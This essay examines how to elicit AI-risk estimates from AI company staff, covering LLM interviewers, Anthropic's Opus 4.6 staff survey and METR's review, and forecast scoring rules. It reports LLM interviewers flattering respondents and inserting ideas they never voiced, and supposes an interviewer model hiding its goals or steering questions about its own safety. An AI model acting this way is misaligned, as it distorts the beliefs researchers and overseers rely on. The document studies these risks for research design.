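People tend to admit more when no person is asking. Chang and Krosnick (2010) randomly assigned people to answer questions on a computer or from an interviewer over an intercom. The computer group showed less social desirability bias and took fewer mental shortcuts. *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* describes a laboratory experiment with 235 people that used the same interviewer's voice throughout. People answered ten questions differently when a voice-only computer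 asked them than when the interviewer asked in person, and they generally disclosed more to the computer.

Using a machine as the interviewer may not help much with risk estimates. People hide drug use from an interviewer partly because they expect disapproval. An engineer who thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe may not mind the interviewer's disapproval, but may worry that an employer or a journalist will find out. A machine interviewer removes the fear of disapproval but adds a log of everything the engineer said. AI company staff know better than most people how a developer can store and read conversations, so firm confidentiality terms probably matter more to them than whether the interviewer is human.

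People can also share more with a bot but put less effort into their answers. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a voice interviewer based on GPT-4o talked to 15 students about their use of AI, and a researcher then asked them about the experience. Five said they had felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was watching or judging them. But another said they hadn't felt the need to "delve deeper" into their answers, and one said that an interview by AI suggests that a company "didn't have time to sit down". Staff might think the same of a researcher who uses a bot to ask them about human extinction, so the invitation should explain why the researcher chose a bot.

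*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to be interviewed by text chat with either a locally hosted AI system or a trained but non-expert person. The interviews took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew out roughly 65% more text. Its questions therefore produced, on average, at most about 83% as much text each as a person's did, although this difference could be due to chance. Only people in the AI group skipped questions. They may have felt less obliged to cooperate, or just freer to refuse, which is desirable when a question touches on an employer's secrets.

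Voice adds problems of its own, according to Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, a review of AI voice interviewers. They judge these systems better than automated phone menus and well suited to sensitive subjects, but less suitable when follow-up questions are crucial. An interview about AI risk is sensitive and also depends on its follow-up questions, so the advice points both ways. (Three of the four authors worked at one company, VKL Research, and helped to write one of the three main field studies they rely on.)

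The review reports that real-time speech recognition got about 11% of words wrong, compared with about 5% for the best systems overall. At 11%, a 300-word answer would contain about 33 errors. Most would be harmless, but one could change "fifteen percent" to "fifty percent". The systems reviewed also worked from a transcript, so they couldn't detect doubt in a respondent's voice. People may also round numbers more when they speak than when they type. Staff should therefore type their probabilities and confirm them on screen, even in a spoken interview.

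### How LLM interviewers go wrong

Zhang and colleagues also classified all 428 of their model interviewer's turns. Of the turns that contained a question, only 9% asked for more detail or an example, and 29% contained two or more questions, although the model had been told to ask one at a time. Participants often answered the first question and ignored the rest. The researchers gave the model only a short prompt and present the figures as a snapshot of one version, so a current model with better instructions might do well.

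Agreeing with the respondent is a more serious fault when the aim is to measure a belief. One student said that companies might use AI to produce data and to train employees in simulations. The interviewer called these great examples and added that AI could "speed up learning processes and even improve accuracy in certain fields". The student had not mentioned speed or accuracy. If the student had mentioned accuracy later, an analyst would have had trouble telling whose idea it was.

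The interviewer then asked about the downsides of "that reliance on AI", though the student had only described some uses of AI. When the student replied that jobs would involve writing inputs for AI instead of solving problems, the interviewer said "you're right" and added that this could affect how many roles companies need, which went beyond the change in responsibilities the student had described.

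In an interview about AI risk, the same habits could change an estimate. Suppose an engineer says, "Our monitoring misses some things." An LLM might reply, "You're right, monitoring can't keep up with deceptive models. How does that affect your estimate?" This reply turns the gaps the engineer mentioned into a general failure, introduces deception and shows which way the interviewer expects the number to go. People accept such summaries too readily, as they did in NORC's experiment with confirmation probes.

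Banning paraphrases would make the interview less pleasant, because the students took them as a sign that the interviewer was listening. A safer way to show attention is to repeat a few of the respondent's own words: "You said your monitoring misses some things. Which things?"

Human interviewers make many of the same mistakes. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) tested an LLM interviewer in 33 simulated interviews about what a client needs from new software, and found it made about as many common mistakes as people do. But the published list of mistakes they started from had no category for asking several questions at once, which their LLM often did in early tests. A count based on human mistakes can therefore miss a fault that is especially common in LLMs.

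Making an LLM better at drawing people out won't necessarily make it more neutral. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, built an interviewer that simulates several ways the conversation could continue and chooses the most promising. It tries to maximise a score:

score = α × planned topics covered − β × burden on the respondent + γ × new relevant topics covered

The formula does not penalise leading questions. A leading question might raise the score if the respondent takes up the suggested topic and the software counts it as the respondent's own. The researchers say that users can add other terms, and a study of beliefs would need one that penalises leading questions.

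*AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns that an AI interviewer may also write summaries that omit relevant details. Analysts should therefore work from the full transcript, not just the summary.

### The model's own estimate

An LLM can both ask the extinction question and answer it. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question, which has no time limit. He compared their responses with the answers AI researchers gave to the same question in 2023 (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

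| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5–15.8% | 0–70% |

The models' answers also agreed on the most likely cause. On average, 88% named loss of control over AI, and almost none named malicious use.

The models' agreement isn't strong evidence that the risk is 10%, because they learned from much of the same text, including published surveys. Surveys, forecasters, researchers or other experts were mentioned in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. For an interview study, the accuracy of these answers matters less than the possibility that a model interviewer could anchor participants to its typical answer.

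The LLM could pass on this anchor openly, by explaining the answer format with "for example, 10%". It could also do so without mentioning a number, by accepting 10% as an ordinary answer but asking people who say 0.1% or 60% to justify themselves. Some of them would probably then move towards the middle. The LLM might also ask many questions about loss of control and few about terrorists. Kauk didn't test whether models interview people this way, but the possibility would make a result hard to interpret. If staff interviewed by an LLM gave a median of 10%, they might believe it, as Hubinger's and Nanda's public statements suggest some do, or they might have drifted towards the interviewer's figure.

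Changing the model can change this tendency. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest, so a researcher who upgrades halfway through a study may also change the interviewer's own estimate. About 54% of the variation in single answers came from differences between models and their reasoning settings, and the rest appeared when the same model answered the same question again. A researcher should use one fixed version throughout, record its settings, and test the interviewer many times before the study, since one good trial interview shows little.

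### How far a conversation can change a belief

A model that tries to persuade people can change their beliefs substantially. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported an experiment with 2,190 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory. Three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory, reduced their belief in it by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

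A language model can influence people's opinions without arguing with them. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, and some of them used an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Afterwards, the opinions of those who had used the assistant leaned towards that side.

Interviewers that mainly ask questions seem to have much less influence. In the Ohio State experiment, an AI interviewer shifted people's views only slightly, and hardly more than a fixed "why" question did. The comparison is rough, because the three experiments covered different subjects and measured opinion differently. But it suggests that most of the danger comes from facts, arguments and opinions that the model adds, and a researcher can largely prevent the model from adding them. It's unclear whether AI researchers are easier or harder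 to influence than the public. They have heard most of the arguments before, but they may respect a strong model's judgement more.

### When the respondent's employer made the model

An Anthropic engineer who discusses the risk of extinction with Claude may assume that colleagues can read the conversation. An engineer who helped to train Claude may also treat the interview as a test of the model, or hesitate to criticise a friend's work. Anthropic's decisions about how Claude discusses its own safety could influence the questions too, even if nobody at the company intended this.

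Kauk offers little help with that last concern. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than those from American developers, but the published results don't compare individual companies. His data are public, so a researcher can look up the estimates of any model they plan to use. But a normal estimate wouldn't show that the model asks neutral questions about its developer.

Researchers could switch to a competitor's model, but staff may not want to describe their work to a system that a rival runs. A model with downloadable weights avoids this problem because it can run on the researchers' own computers, but this doesn't remove the model's opinion from the interview. In Kauk's study, models with downloadable weights gave about the same estimates as other models.

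No LLM is a fully reliable interviewer about the dangers of models like itself. An engineer might say that current models could be hiding their goals from safety tests. If the engineer is right, an interviewer built on one of those models is poorly suited to choosing follow-up questions. Training a model to reassure users about its safety could also distort this part of the interview, even if the model has no hidden goals. A person or a fixed form should ask about deception and loss of control, and a person should analyse the answers.

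### Checks on the interviewer

An instruction not to mention a probability before the respondent does is not enough, because Zhang and colleagues' interviewer often broke a simpler rule. The program should check every draft question and block any digit, number word or phrase such as "a coin flip", unless the respondent has already used it or the researcher wrote it into the script. A second model can check each draft for expressions of agreement and new arguments. The delay of a few seconds matters less in a typed chat than in a spoken one. Human interviewers should follow the same rule and record their interviews so that someone can check that they did.

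To find out how often questions lead respondents, two people can code the probes without knowing who wrote them. For each probe, the coders read everything the respondent had said up to that point and then answer five questions:

- Does it introduce a fact, argument or risk that the respondent hadn't mentioned?
- Does it assume something the respondent hadn't said?
- Does it praise or agree with the respondent's opinion?
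- Does it change the meaning of what it paraphrases?
- Does it contain a new number?

LLMs often have a recognisable style, so the coders should also guess whether a person or an LLM wrote each probe. If they usually guess correctly, their opinions of LLMs may have affected the coding. Even a low rate of leading probes matters. If one probe in 20 is leading and each interview contains eight probes, about a third of interviews will include at least one leading probe (1 − 0.95^8 = 34%).

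Coding can't show whether leading probes changed anyone's estimate, so the researcher has to assign staff to interviewers at random to find out. If staff chose their own interviewer, the interviewer's effect couldn't be separated from differences between the people who chose each one. Everyone should type an estimate into the same form, answer follow-up questions from a person or an LLM, and then type a second estimate.

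Comparing only the final estimates would miss all but large effects, because staff disagree so much. Suppose their estimates typically vary by a factor of five either side of the middle. With 30 people per interviewer, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if one group's typical estimate were about three times the other's. Comparing how much each person's estimate changed is more sensitive. If those changes typically vary by a factor of 1.6, the same 60 people could reveal a difference of about 40%.

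Staff may adjust their first estimate if they know that a colleague or their employer's model will question them about it next, and this comparison can't detect that effect. The researcher can prevent it by telling staff who or what will conduct the interview only after they have typed the first number, provided that the consent form lists every possible interviewer and anyone can still withdraw.

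## A case: Anthropic's follow-ups to its own staff survey

In early 2026 Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff to forecast what a new model could do, then questioned some of them about their answers. The forecasts did not cover the chance of a catastrophe, but the case shows what can happen when a company questions its own employees about their forecasts. It is also unusually well documented, because an outside reviewer saw the questionnaire.

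The model was Claude Opus 4.6. Under its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to take extra precautions once a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company had previously used automated tests to show that a model fell short of this, but Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, it therefore relied mainly on a staff survey. The survey asked whether, with better tools and scaffolding, Opus 4.6 was more likely than not to become "a drop-in replacement for an entry-level (L4) researcher" within three months. (L4 is a junior grade at Anthropic, and scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.)

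| First answer | Staff |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely within three months, with improvements | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Several of the five who didn't answer "unlikely" had given other answers that seemed to contradict this one. For example, they doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with a person's help, or reported that it had made them only slightly more productive. Anthropic contacted all five and wrote that each had "been forecasting an easier or different threshold" or held "more pessimistic views upon reflection". It then reported the result as 0 of 16.

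Anthropic didn't present this as conclusive. It said the case that the model fell below the threshold was more tenuous than for any earlier model, and it expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous. The five changed answers made little difference to the safeguards, because Anthropic published the kind of risk report that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold, and the required security was already in place. But the zero doesn't reflect some disagreement among respondents, some of whom felt that Opus 4.6 might already be close to the threshold if it had powerful enough scaffolding.

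### What METR criticised

On 8 May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published a review of the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that relied on this survey (METR, 2026). The same day it released an updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR called a criticism significant if it cast meaningful doubt on a claim, and minor if it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion.

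| Criticism of the survey | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest available answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff may be poorly calibrated about how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied higher risk | Minor |
| The title, opening line and a table heading may have influenced answers | Minor |
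| Only 16 people responded | Minor |
| The Risk Report left out that the scaffolding improvements were "modest" | Minor |

The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An engineer who thinks the chance is 45% and a colleague who thinks it is 0.1% would both choose it. The Risk Report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but 16 answers of 45% would hardly support that conclusion. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. The second suggestion is better because the first would still put 2% and 40% in the same category.

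The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the stricter level of safeguards Anthropic was considering. Its first line described it as "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". METR saw nothing inappropriate in stating the purpose, but thought the title and this line could make staff somewhat more likely to give answers that would rule out ASL-4. The effect could also go the other way, because a researcher who wants stricter safeguards can see which answer would lead to them. The table heading seems worse because it introduced the main question as one about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees could see what their employer expected.

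The sample was too small to show that the view was rare. Even if Anthropic had chosen 16 people at random and none had thought replacement likely, as many as 17% of its technical staff could still have thought so. At that rate, a random sample of 16 would include no one who did about 5% of the time (0.83^16).

The missing answer came from one of the five people Anthropic contacted, who never directly said that the model fell below the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and the Risk Report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR more accurately reported that, after the follow-ups, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. The numerical difference is small, but Anthropic had substituted its own interpretation for the respondent's answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct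 this and to add the word "modest", so the updated review drops both criticisms.

### What METR did not find

METR had no reason to think that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on the five employees to lower their estimates, but it couldn't rule this out because it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It didn't rate any criticism as "critical", the level it reserved for problems likely to affect the report's main conclusion.

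METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It relied on its own tests of the model, and on people having used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic also sent METR further information, including examples of the model's mistakes, which pointed towards a lower risk. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report.

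Some of METR's doubts would have remained even with a perfect survey. For instance, AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could replace a junior researcher, if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

METR wasn't fully independent in this review. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although Anthropic removed nothing. The published criticisms were severe, which suggests that this arrangement didn't soften them much.

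### Why the follow-ups were both a check and a bias

The follow-ups revealed a problem with the question, which some respondents had answered with an easier threshold in mind. Without the follow-ups, Anthropic would have reported that nearly a third of respondents considered replacement likely or already possible. Contradictory answers are a good reason to ask what someone meant, and a cognitive interviewer would have asked too.

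The 11 people who answered "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the question. One of them might have taken "drop-in replacement" to include everything a new colleague learns to do in their first year, which is a harder test than Anthropic intended. Anthropic reported no follow-ups with this group. This is selective follow-up, in which the researcher probes the answers on one side of a question and accepts those on the other. If only people who gave high answers can revise them, the number of high answers can fall but can't rise.

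Suppose 20 engineers answer a similar question, and ten of them think replacement is likely in the sense the researcher intended. Two of these ten answer "unlikely" because they imagine a harder test, and two of the other ten answer "likely" because they imagine an easier one.

| | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 10 | 10 |
| After following up only "likely" answers | 8 | 12 |
| After following up everyone | 10 | 10 |

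Both people who change their answers in the second row do so sincerely, and both are right to. The first count was correct only because two engineers had made the opposite mistake, which cancelled out theirs. Nobody spoke to those engineers, so the new total is wrong.

Selective follow-up can also make a result more accurate. Suppose only one of the 20 engineers thinks replacement is likely, but four others say it is because they misread the question as setting a lower bar. Follow-up then corrects the count from five to one. When few people hold a view, most of those who seem to hold it may have misread the question. Anthropic may well have been in this position, given what METR later concluded about the model. But the follow-ups couldn't show that, since they would have lowered the count whether or not the lower count was more accurate.

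It's harder to interpret the answers of people who became more pessimistic "upon reflection", because they may have understood the question the first time. Suppose all 16 staff had been torn, and each would have answered "likely" on half the days. About eight would say "likely" the first time, and about four of those would switch if someone asked them to reconsider. About four of the other eight would switch to "likely", but only if someone asked them too. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the five had misread the question and how many had changed their minds. This matters because a person's first answer is invalid if they misread the question, but both answers are valid if they changed their mind.

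The wording of the follow-ups also matters, but neither the system card nor METR's review gives it. "What did you take 'drop-in replacement' to mean?" is neutral, whereas "Did you really mean a full replacement?" suggests that the answer was too high. NORC's experiment with confirmation probes found that people too readily accept others' interpretations of their answers. And if staff learn that only high answers lead to a message from a colleague, some may give a lower answer next time to avoid the conversation.

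METR's "minor" rating for selective follow-up is reasonable as a judgement about the overall risk, because other evidence supported the conclusion. But the follow-ups had a large effect on the survey itself, reducing the count from five to zero.

Anthropic could have avoided the bias by following up with all 16 respondents, which would have taken less than three hours at ten minutes each. In a larger survey, researchers can follow up a random sample of each group. Suppose 60 of 300 staff answer "likely" and 240 answer "unlikely", and an interviewer speaks to 30 from each group. If 15 of the first 30 and three of the second 30 had misread the question and should switch, the corrected number of "likely" answers is 54 (60 × 50% + 240 × 10%). Following up only the "likely" group would have given 30, because it would have missed the estimated 24 people in the larger group who should switch to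 "likely".

Researchers can still use contradictions to decide whom to contact, as long as they apply the rule in both directions. One respondent in the Opus 4.6 survey reported a 700% productivity gain. If that person also thought replacement unlikely, they warranted a follow-up as much as someone who expected replacement but reported a small gain. Whatever rule researchers use, they should publish the counts from before and after the follow-ups, as Anthropic did in the system card.

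Testing the question on a few similar staff first would probably have been better still, because it could have revealed the easier threshold that some respondents had in mind.

### What happened with later models

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, reports that one respondent thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after "a clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6, but it didn't hold one this time.

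Publishing the answers without selective follow-ups was an improvement. But the prediction that the answers would fall relied on a procedure that could not have raised them. If Anthropic still thought staff were misreading the question, rewording it would have been better.

If the one respondent and the four were different people, 28% of the staff gave a high answer about Mythos Preview, compared with 31% for Opus 4.6. This is odd, since Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a striking leap in capability. The samples are small enough that the result could be due to chance, or the second group may have been more sceptical in general. Staff may also expect more of a junior researcher once models take over the easier parts of the job. Whatever the explanation, the question distinguished poorly between a stronger model and a weaker one.

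METR sent Anthropic a draft list of its criticisms on 25 March, about two weeks before the Mythos Preview card came out. The card doesn't say whether this was related to the lack of follow-ups. It acknowledges the same kind of bias elsewhere. When staff credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions, Anthropic investigated and found that they were real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind, and added that its "focus on positive claims provides some selection bias".

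By then Anthropic had also changed the threshold. A model would now cross it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The main evidence that Mythos Preview fell short came from everyday use. Anthropic calls this a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who based it partly on interactions with employees. The company was therefore still relying on its staff's opinions, but it gathered them through informal conversations, which are much harder for an outsider to check than a questionnaire.

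Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a model released on 28 May, says that Anthropic ran no new survey for it. Anthropic reasoned that the model was less capable than Mythos Preview, so the earlier conclusions still applied. That reasoning couldn't apply to Mythos 5, which was Anthropic's most capable model when it came out in June. Even so, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports no survey on whether the model could replace a researcher. Anthropic relied on everyday use, benchmark trends, examples of the model's failures and internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research, most of which it kept private.

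The failures are one-sided evidence too, because Anthropic had Claude search 886 work sessions for problems. But the same card gives readers a fairer picture by describing four sessions that Anthropic chose because their value was close to the median.

Neither of these two cards reports asking the replacement question again, so METR's advice about surveys seems to have had little effect on it. METR had also recommended relying more on other evidence, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic did come to rely more on trends, though it mainly published an index that combines benchmark scores. In August it released a new Risk Report. Webull reports that Anthropic thought AI had significantly sped up its research but not yet doubled its speed, and that it was less confident of this than before.

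Dropping the survey made some sense after the threshold changed, but it also ended an easy way to record what staff believed. Anthropic could have kept a neutral version of the question, collected percentages instead of categories, and asked the same people about each new model. Readers could then have seen whether staff's estimates were rising.

### Whether staff can judge AI's effect on their work

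Anthropic also asks staff how much more productive AI makes them. The median answer for Opus 4.6 was a 100% gain, or twice as much work. For Mythos Preview, The Decoder reports a median of about four times as much work in a March 2026 survey of 130 employees. It also reports that Anthropic believes the true figure is somewhat lower. The company cites METR's research on how developers overestimate such gains.

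METR's best-known evidence comes from a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced software developers worked on tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR puts the average overestimate at 40 percentage points.

The slowdown result is out of date because today's models are far more capable. METR's second trial, in late 2025, suggested a speed-up, but the estimate was unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do some of their tasks without AI. Subtracting 40 points from a 2026 estimate to correct it would be a mistake. But people may still be wrong about whether AI helped them, even when they have just finished the work.

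This evidence is a good reason to give Anthropic's survey less weight, but it doesn't suggest that the model was more dangerous than the survey indicated. The developers in the trial overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's staff made a similar mistake about replacement, Opus 4.6 was even further from the threshold than they thought. Anthropic also doubted the high answers partly because some of the people who gave them had reported very low productivity gains. The evidence weakens that reason, since those reports may have been wrong. Someone could also gain little from a model today and still expect better scaffolding to make it a good researcher.

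In May 2026 METR published a larger survey, in which 349 technical workers estimated how AI had changed their work. METR asked separately about speed and value, because AI can save a lot of time on things that hardly matter. If someone spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, the week's work would have taken 3.9 times as long without AI (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), even if the website is almost worthless.

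The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked about value. Answers to two of the value questions differed noticeably, though they should have been roughly equivalent. An AI company that changes the wording of its productivity question between models could therefore mistake the effect of the new wording for progress.

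METR had other reasons to distrust the numbers. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could see public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group it looked at, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR leans towards thinking this knowledge made them more accurate, but they could also have overcorrected. The respondents may not be typical, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

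METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, define it carefully and survey enough people. It also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may give less biased answers than staff give about their own work. Asking them would help with forecasts of whether a model can replace a researcher, but probably not with estimates of extinction risk, because managing a team doesn't give anyone special insight into that.

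The survey also asked the same question about other years. The median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would let it compare that forecast with what they report for March 2027.

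## Scoring the estimates

METR will need a rule for scoring its respondents' forecast for March 2027, and a researcher who has recorded probabilities from AI company staff will need one too. A forecast of a benchmark result that comes out next month is easy to score. Checking probabilities for rare events takes far more forecasts than most people expect, and nobody can score an estimate of extinction.

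### Scoring a single forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an engineer gives a 20% chance that a model will pass a test by March. The engineer scores 0.64 ((0.2 − 1)²) if the model passes and 0.04 (0.2²) if it doesn't.

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Written as a penalty, it is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The engineer's penalty is 1.61 (−ln 0.2) if the model passes and 0.22 (−ln 0.8) if it doesn't.

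Both rules reward people for saying what they believe. If the engineer believes 20%, saying so gives an expected Brier score of 0.16 (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04), while saying 10% or 30% gives a worse score of 0.17. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

The two rules differ most when someone gives a small probability to an event that then happens.

| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Logarithmic penalty if it happens |
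|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.21 |

When an event happens, the Brier score penalizes a forecaster who gave it a 0.01% chance only slightly more than one who gave it 1%, although the first thought it 100 times less likely. Under the logarithmic score, the first forecaster's penalty is twice the second's. The logarithmic penalty is infinite if a forecaster answered 0%, so one such answer can outweigh an otherwise excellent record. A researcher could use the Brier score for everyday questions and add the logarithmic score for rare events, after checking that anyone who answered 0% meant it.

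### Scoring a set of forecasts

A calibration curve shows whether someone's probabilities match how often events happen. Suppose staff give a 10% chance to 40 events, 50% to 30 and 90% to 30, and eight, 15 and 21 of them happen, respectively. The curve plots the stated 10%, 50% and 90% against the actual 20%, 50% and 70%. These staff were too confident at both ends. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts, which here is 10 percentage points (0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 20). Some of the gap could be luck. Even if 10% is the right probability for 40 independent events, eight or more will happen about 4% of the time.

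For quantities such as benchmark scores, the researcher can check coverage, which is the share of ranges that contain the true value. If an engineer gives 20 ranges, all stated at or rescaled to 80% confidence, about 16 should contain the true value. If only 11 do, the ranges are probably too narrow, because a well-calibrated person would get 11 or fewer only about 1% of the time. The score also has to account for the width of the ranges, because an engineer could get exactly 80% coverage by answering "0 to 100" 16 times and giving absurd ranges for the other four questions.

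### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s, scores experts on both calibration and informativeness. Each expert answers calibration questions, to which the researcher knows the answers or soon will. For each question, the expert gives three values that the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall in a well-calibrated expert's four bins about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times.

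| | Lowest bin | Second | Third | Highest bin | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Engineer | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0.005 |
| Colleague | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.83 |

To get the calibration score, the analyst first measures how far the counts are from the expected ones:

T = 2 × sum of [observed count × ln(observed count / expected count)]

T is 12.8 for the engineer and 0.9 for the colleague. The calibration score is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least that large, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

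The second score, information, measures how concentrated an expert's answers are compared with an even spread over the whole plausible range. An expert's weight in the panel is proportional to calibration times information, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. Even if the engineer's information score is twice the colleague's, the colleague gets 99% of the weight. The case for testing experts is strong. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

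The claim that weighted panels outperform equally weighted ones is more disputed. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that an early comparison over 45 studies gave weighted panels an advantage, because it judged the panels on the same questions that had set the weights and by the same product of scores that the weighting method rewards.

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) dealt with the first half of the objection. In 49 studies with 530 experts, they used 80% of the calibration questions to set the experts' weights and tested the panels on the rest, repeating this for different splits. The weighted panel had the higher combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. They also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel, and found that luck couldn't explain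 how much experts differed in performance.

But they still judged the panels by the product of the two scores, and the weighted panels did better only on information. The weighted panels' ranges were narrower but slightly less well calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. In a separate comparison of best guesses, averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as the weighted panels' errors, and 1.46 times as large as those of panels that combined the experts' full distributions equally. Most of the improvement therefore came from including every expert's uncertainty, since the equally weighted panels' errors were only about 13% larger than the weighted panels' errors.

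The weights can also depend heavily on a few questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, while many studies ask each expert roughly ten questions. Calleo (2026) notes in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that calibration questions are often related, for example when they ask about the same indicator in several regions. One shared surprise then pushes many answers into the outer bins at once. In his simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, he estimates that 18–21 questions carried as much information as 11–13 unrelated ones.

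For AI company staff, equal weights make a better headline result. A researcher who wants to know what staff believe has no reason to discard most of them, and narrower ranges are a doubtful improvement on a subject where people are usually overconfident. The result weighted by calibration performance is still worth publishing too, since a large difference between the two would show that the staff who did well on the calibration questions see the risk differently.

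### Why small probabilities are hard to check

Suppose staff give a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events. If 1% is right, four or more of them will happen only about 2% of the time. If the true rate is 5%, four or more will happen about 74% of the time. So four or more events would be good evidence that the estimates were too low, but a researcher who required that many would miss a fivefold underestimate about a quarter of the time.

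It is even harder to show that 1% is too high. The strongest evidence would be that none of the 100 events happens, but there is a 37% chance of that even if 1% is right. The researcher would need about 300 events, none of which happened, before 1% began to look implausible (0.99^300 = 4.9%).

These figures assume that the events are unrelated, but events in AI usually are related. Companies copy each other's methods, buy the same chips and test models on the same benchmarks, so one advance can cause a dozen events that looked separate. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a breakthrough in AI hacking this year. If it happens, each of 100 kinds of incident has a 10% chance of happening this year, and if it doesn't, none of them will. Each incident still has a 1% chance overall, but four or more now happen about 10% of the time, roughly five times as often as if they were unrelated, and there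 is a 90% chance that none happens. A forecaster who correctly gave each incident a 1% chance would therefore usually seem to have overestimated the risk, and would occasionally seem to have greatly underestimated it.

Extra questions about the same subject help less than questions about unrelated subjects. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions in Cooke's format has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, they are equivalent to at most about 15 unrelated ones, however many there are. It's better to spread questions over subjects with different causes, such as hacking, chip supply, regulation and robotics. Adding people doesn't make up for having too few unrelated questions, because if 40 staff each answer the same 12 questions, the researcher has 480 forecasts but only 12 outcomes.

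### Calibration questions for AI company staff

Good calibration questions resemble the risks of interest, have clear answers within a few months, and include some unlikely events. Four subjects seem promising.

| Subject | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results | What will a rival's next model score on a named test, according to its system card? | Staff may know their own model's score already |
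| Incident counts | How many incidents will a named public database add in March? | The count depends on who reports incidents |
| Release dates | Will a named company release a new flagship model by 30 June? | Staff at that company may decide the date |
| Internal metrics | Will a person have to correct fewer than half of the AI's code changes in the last week of June? | The answer may be confidential |

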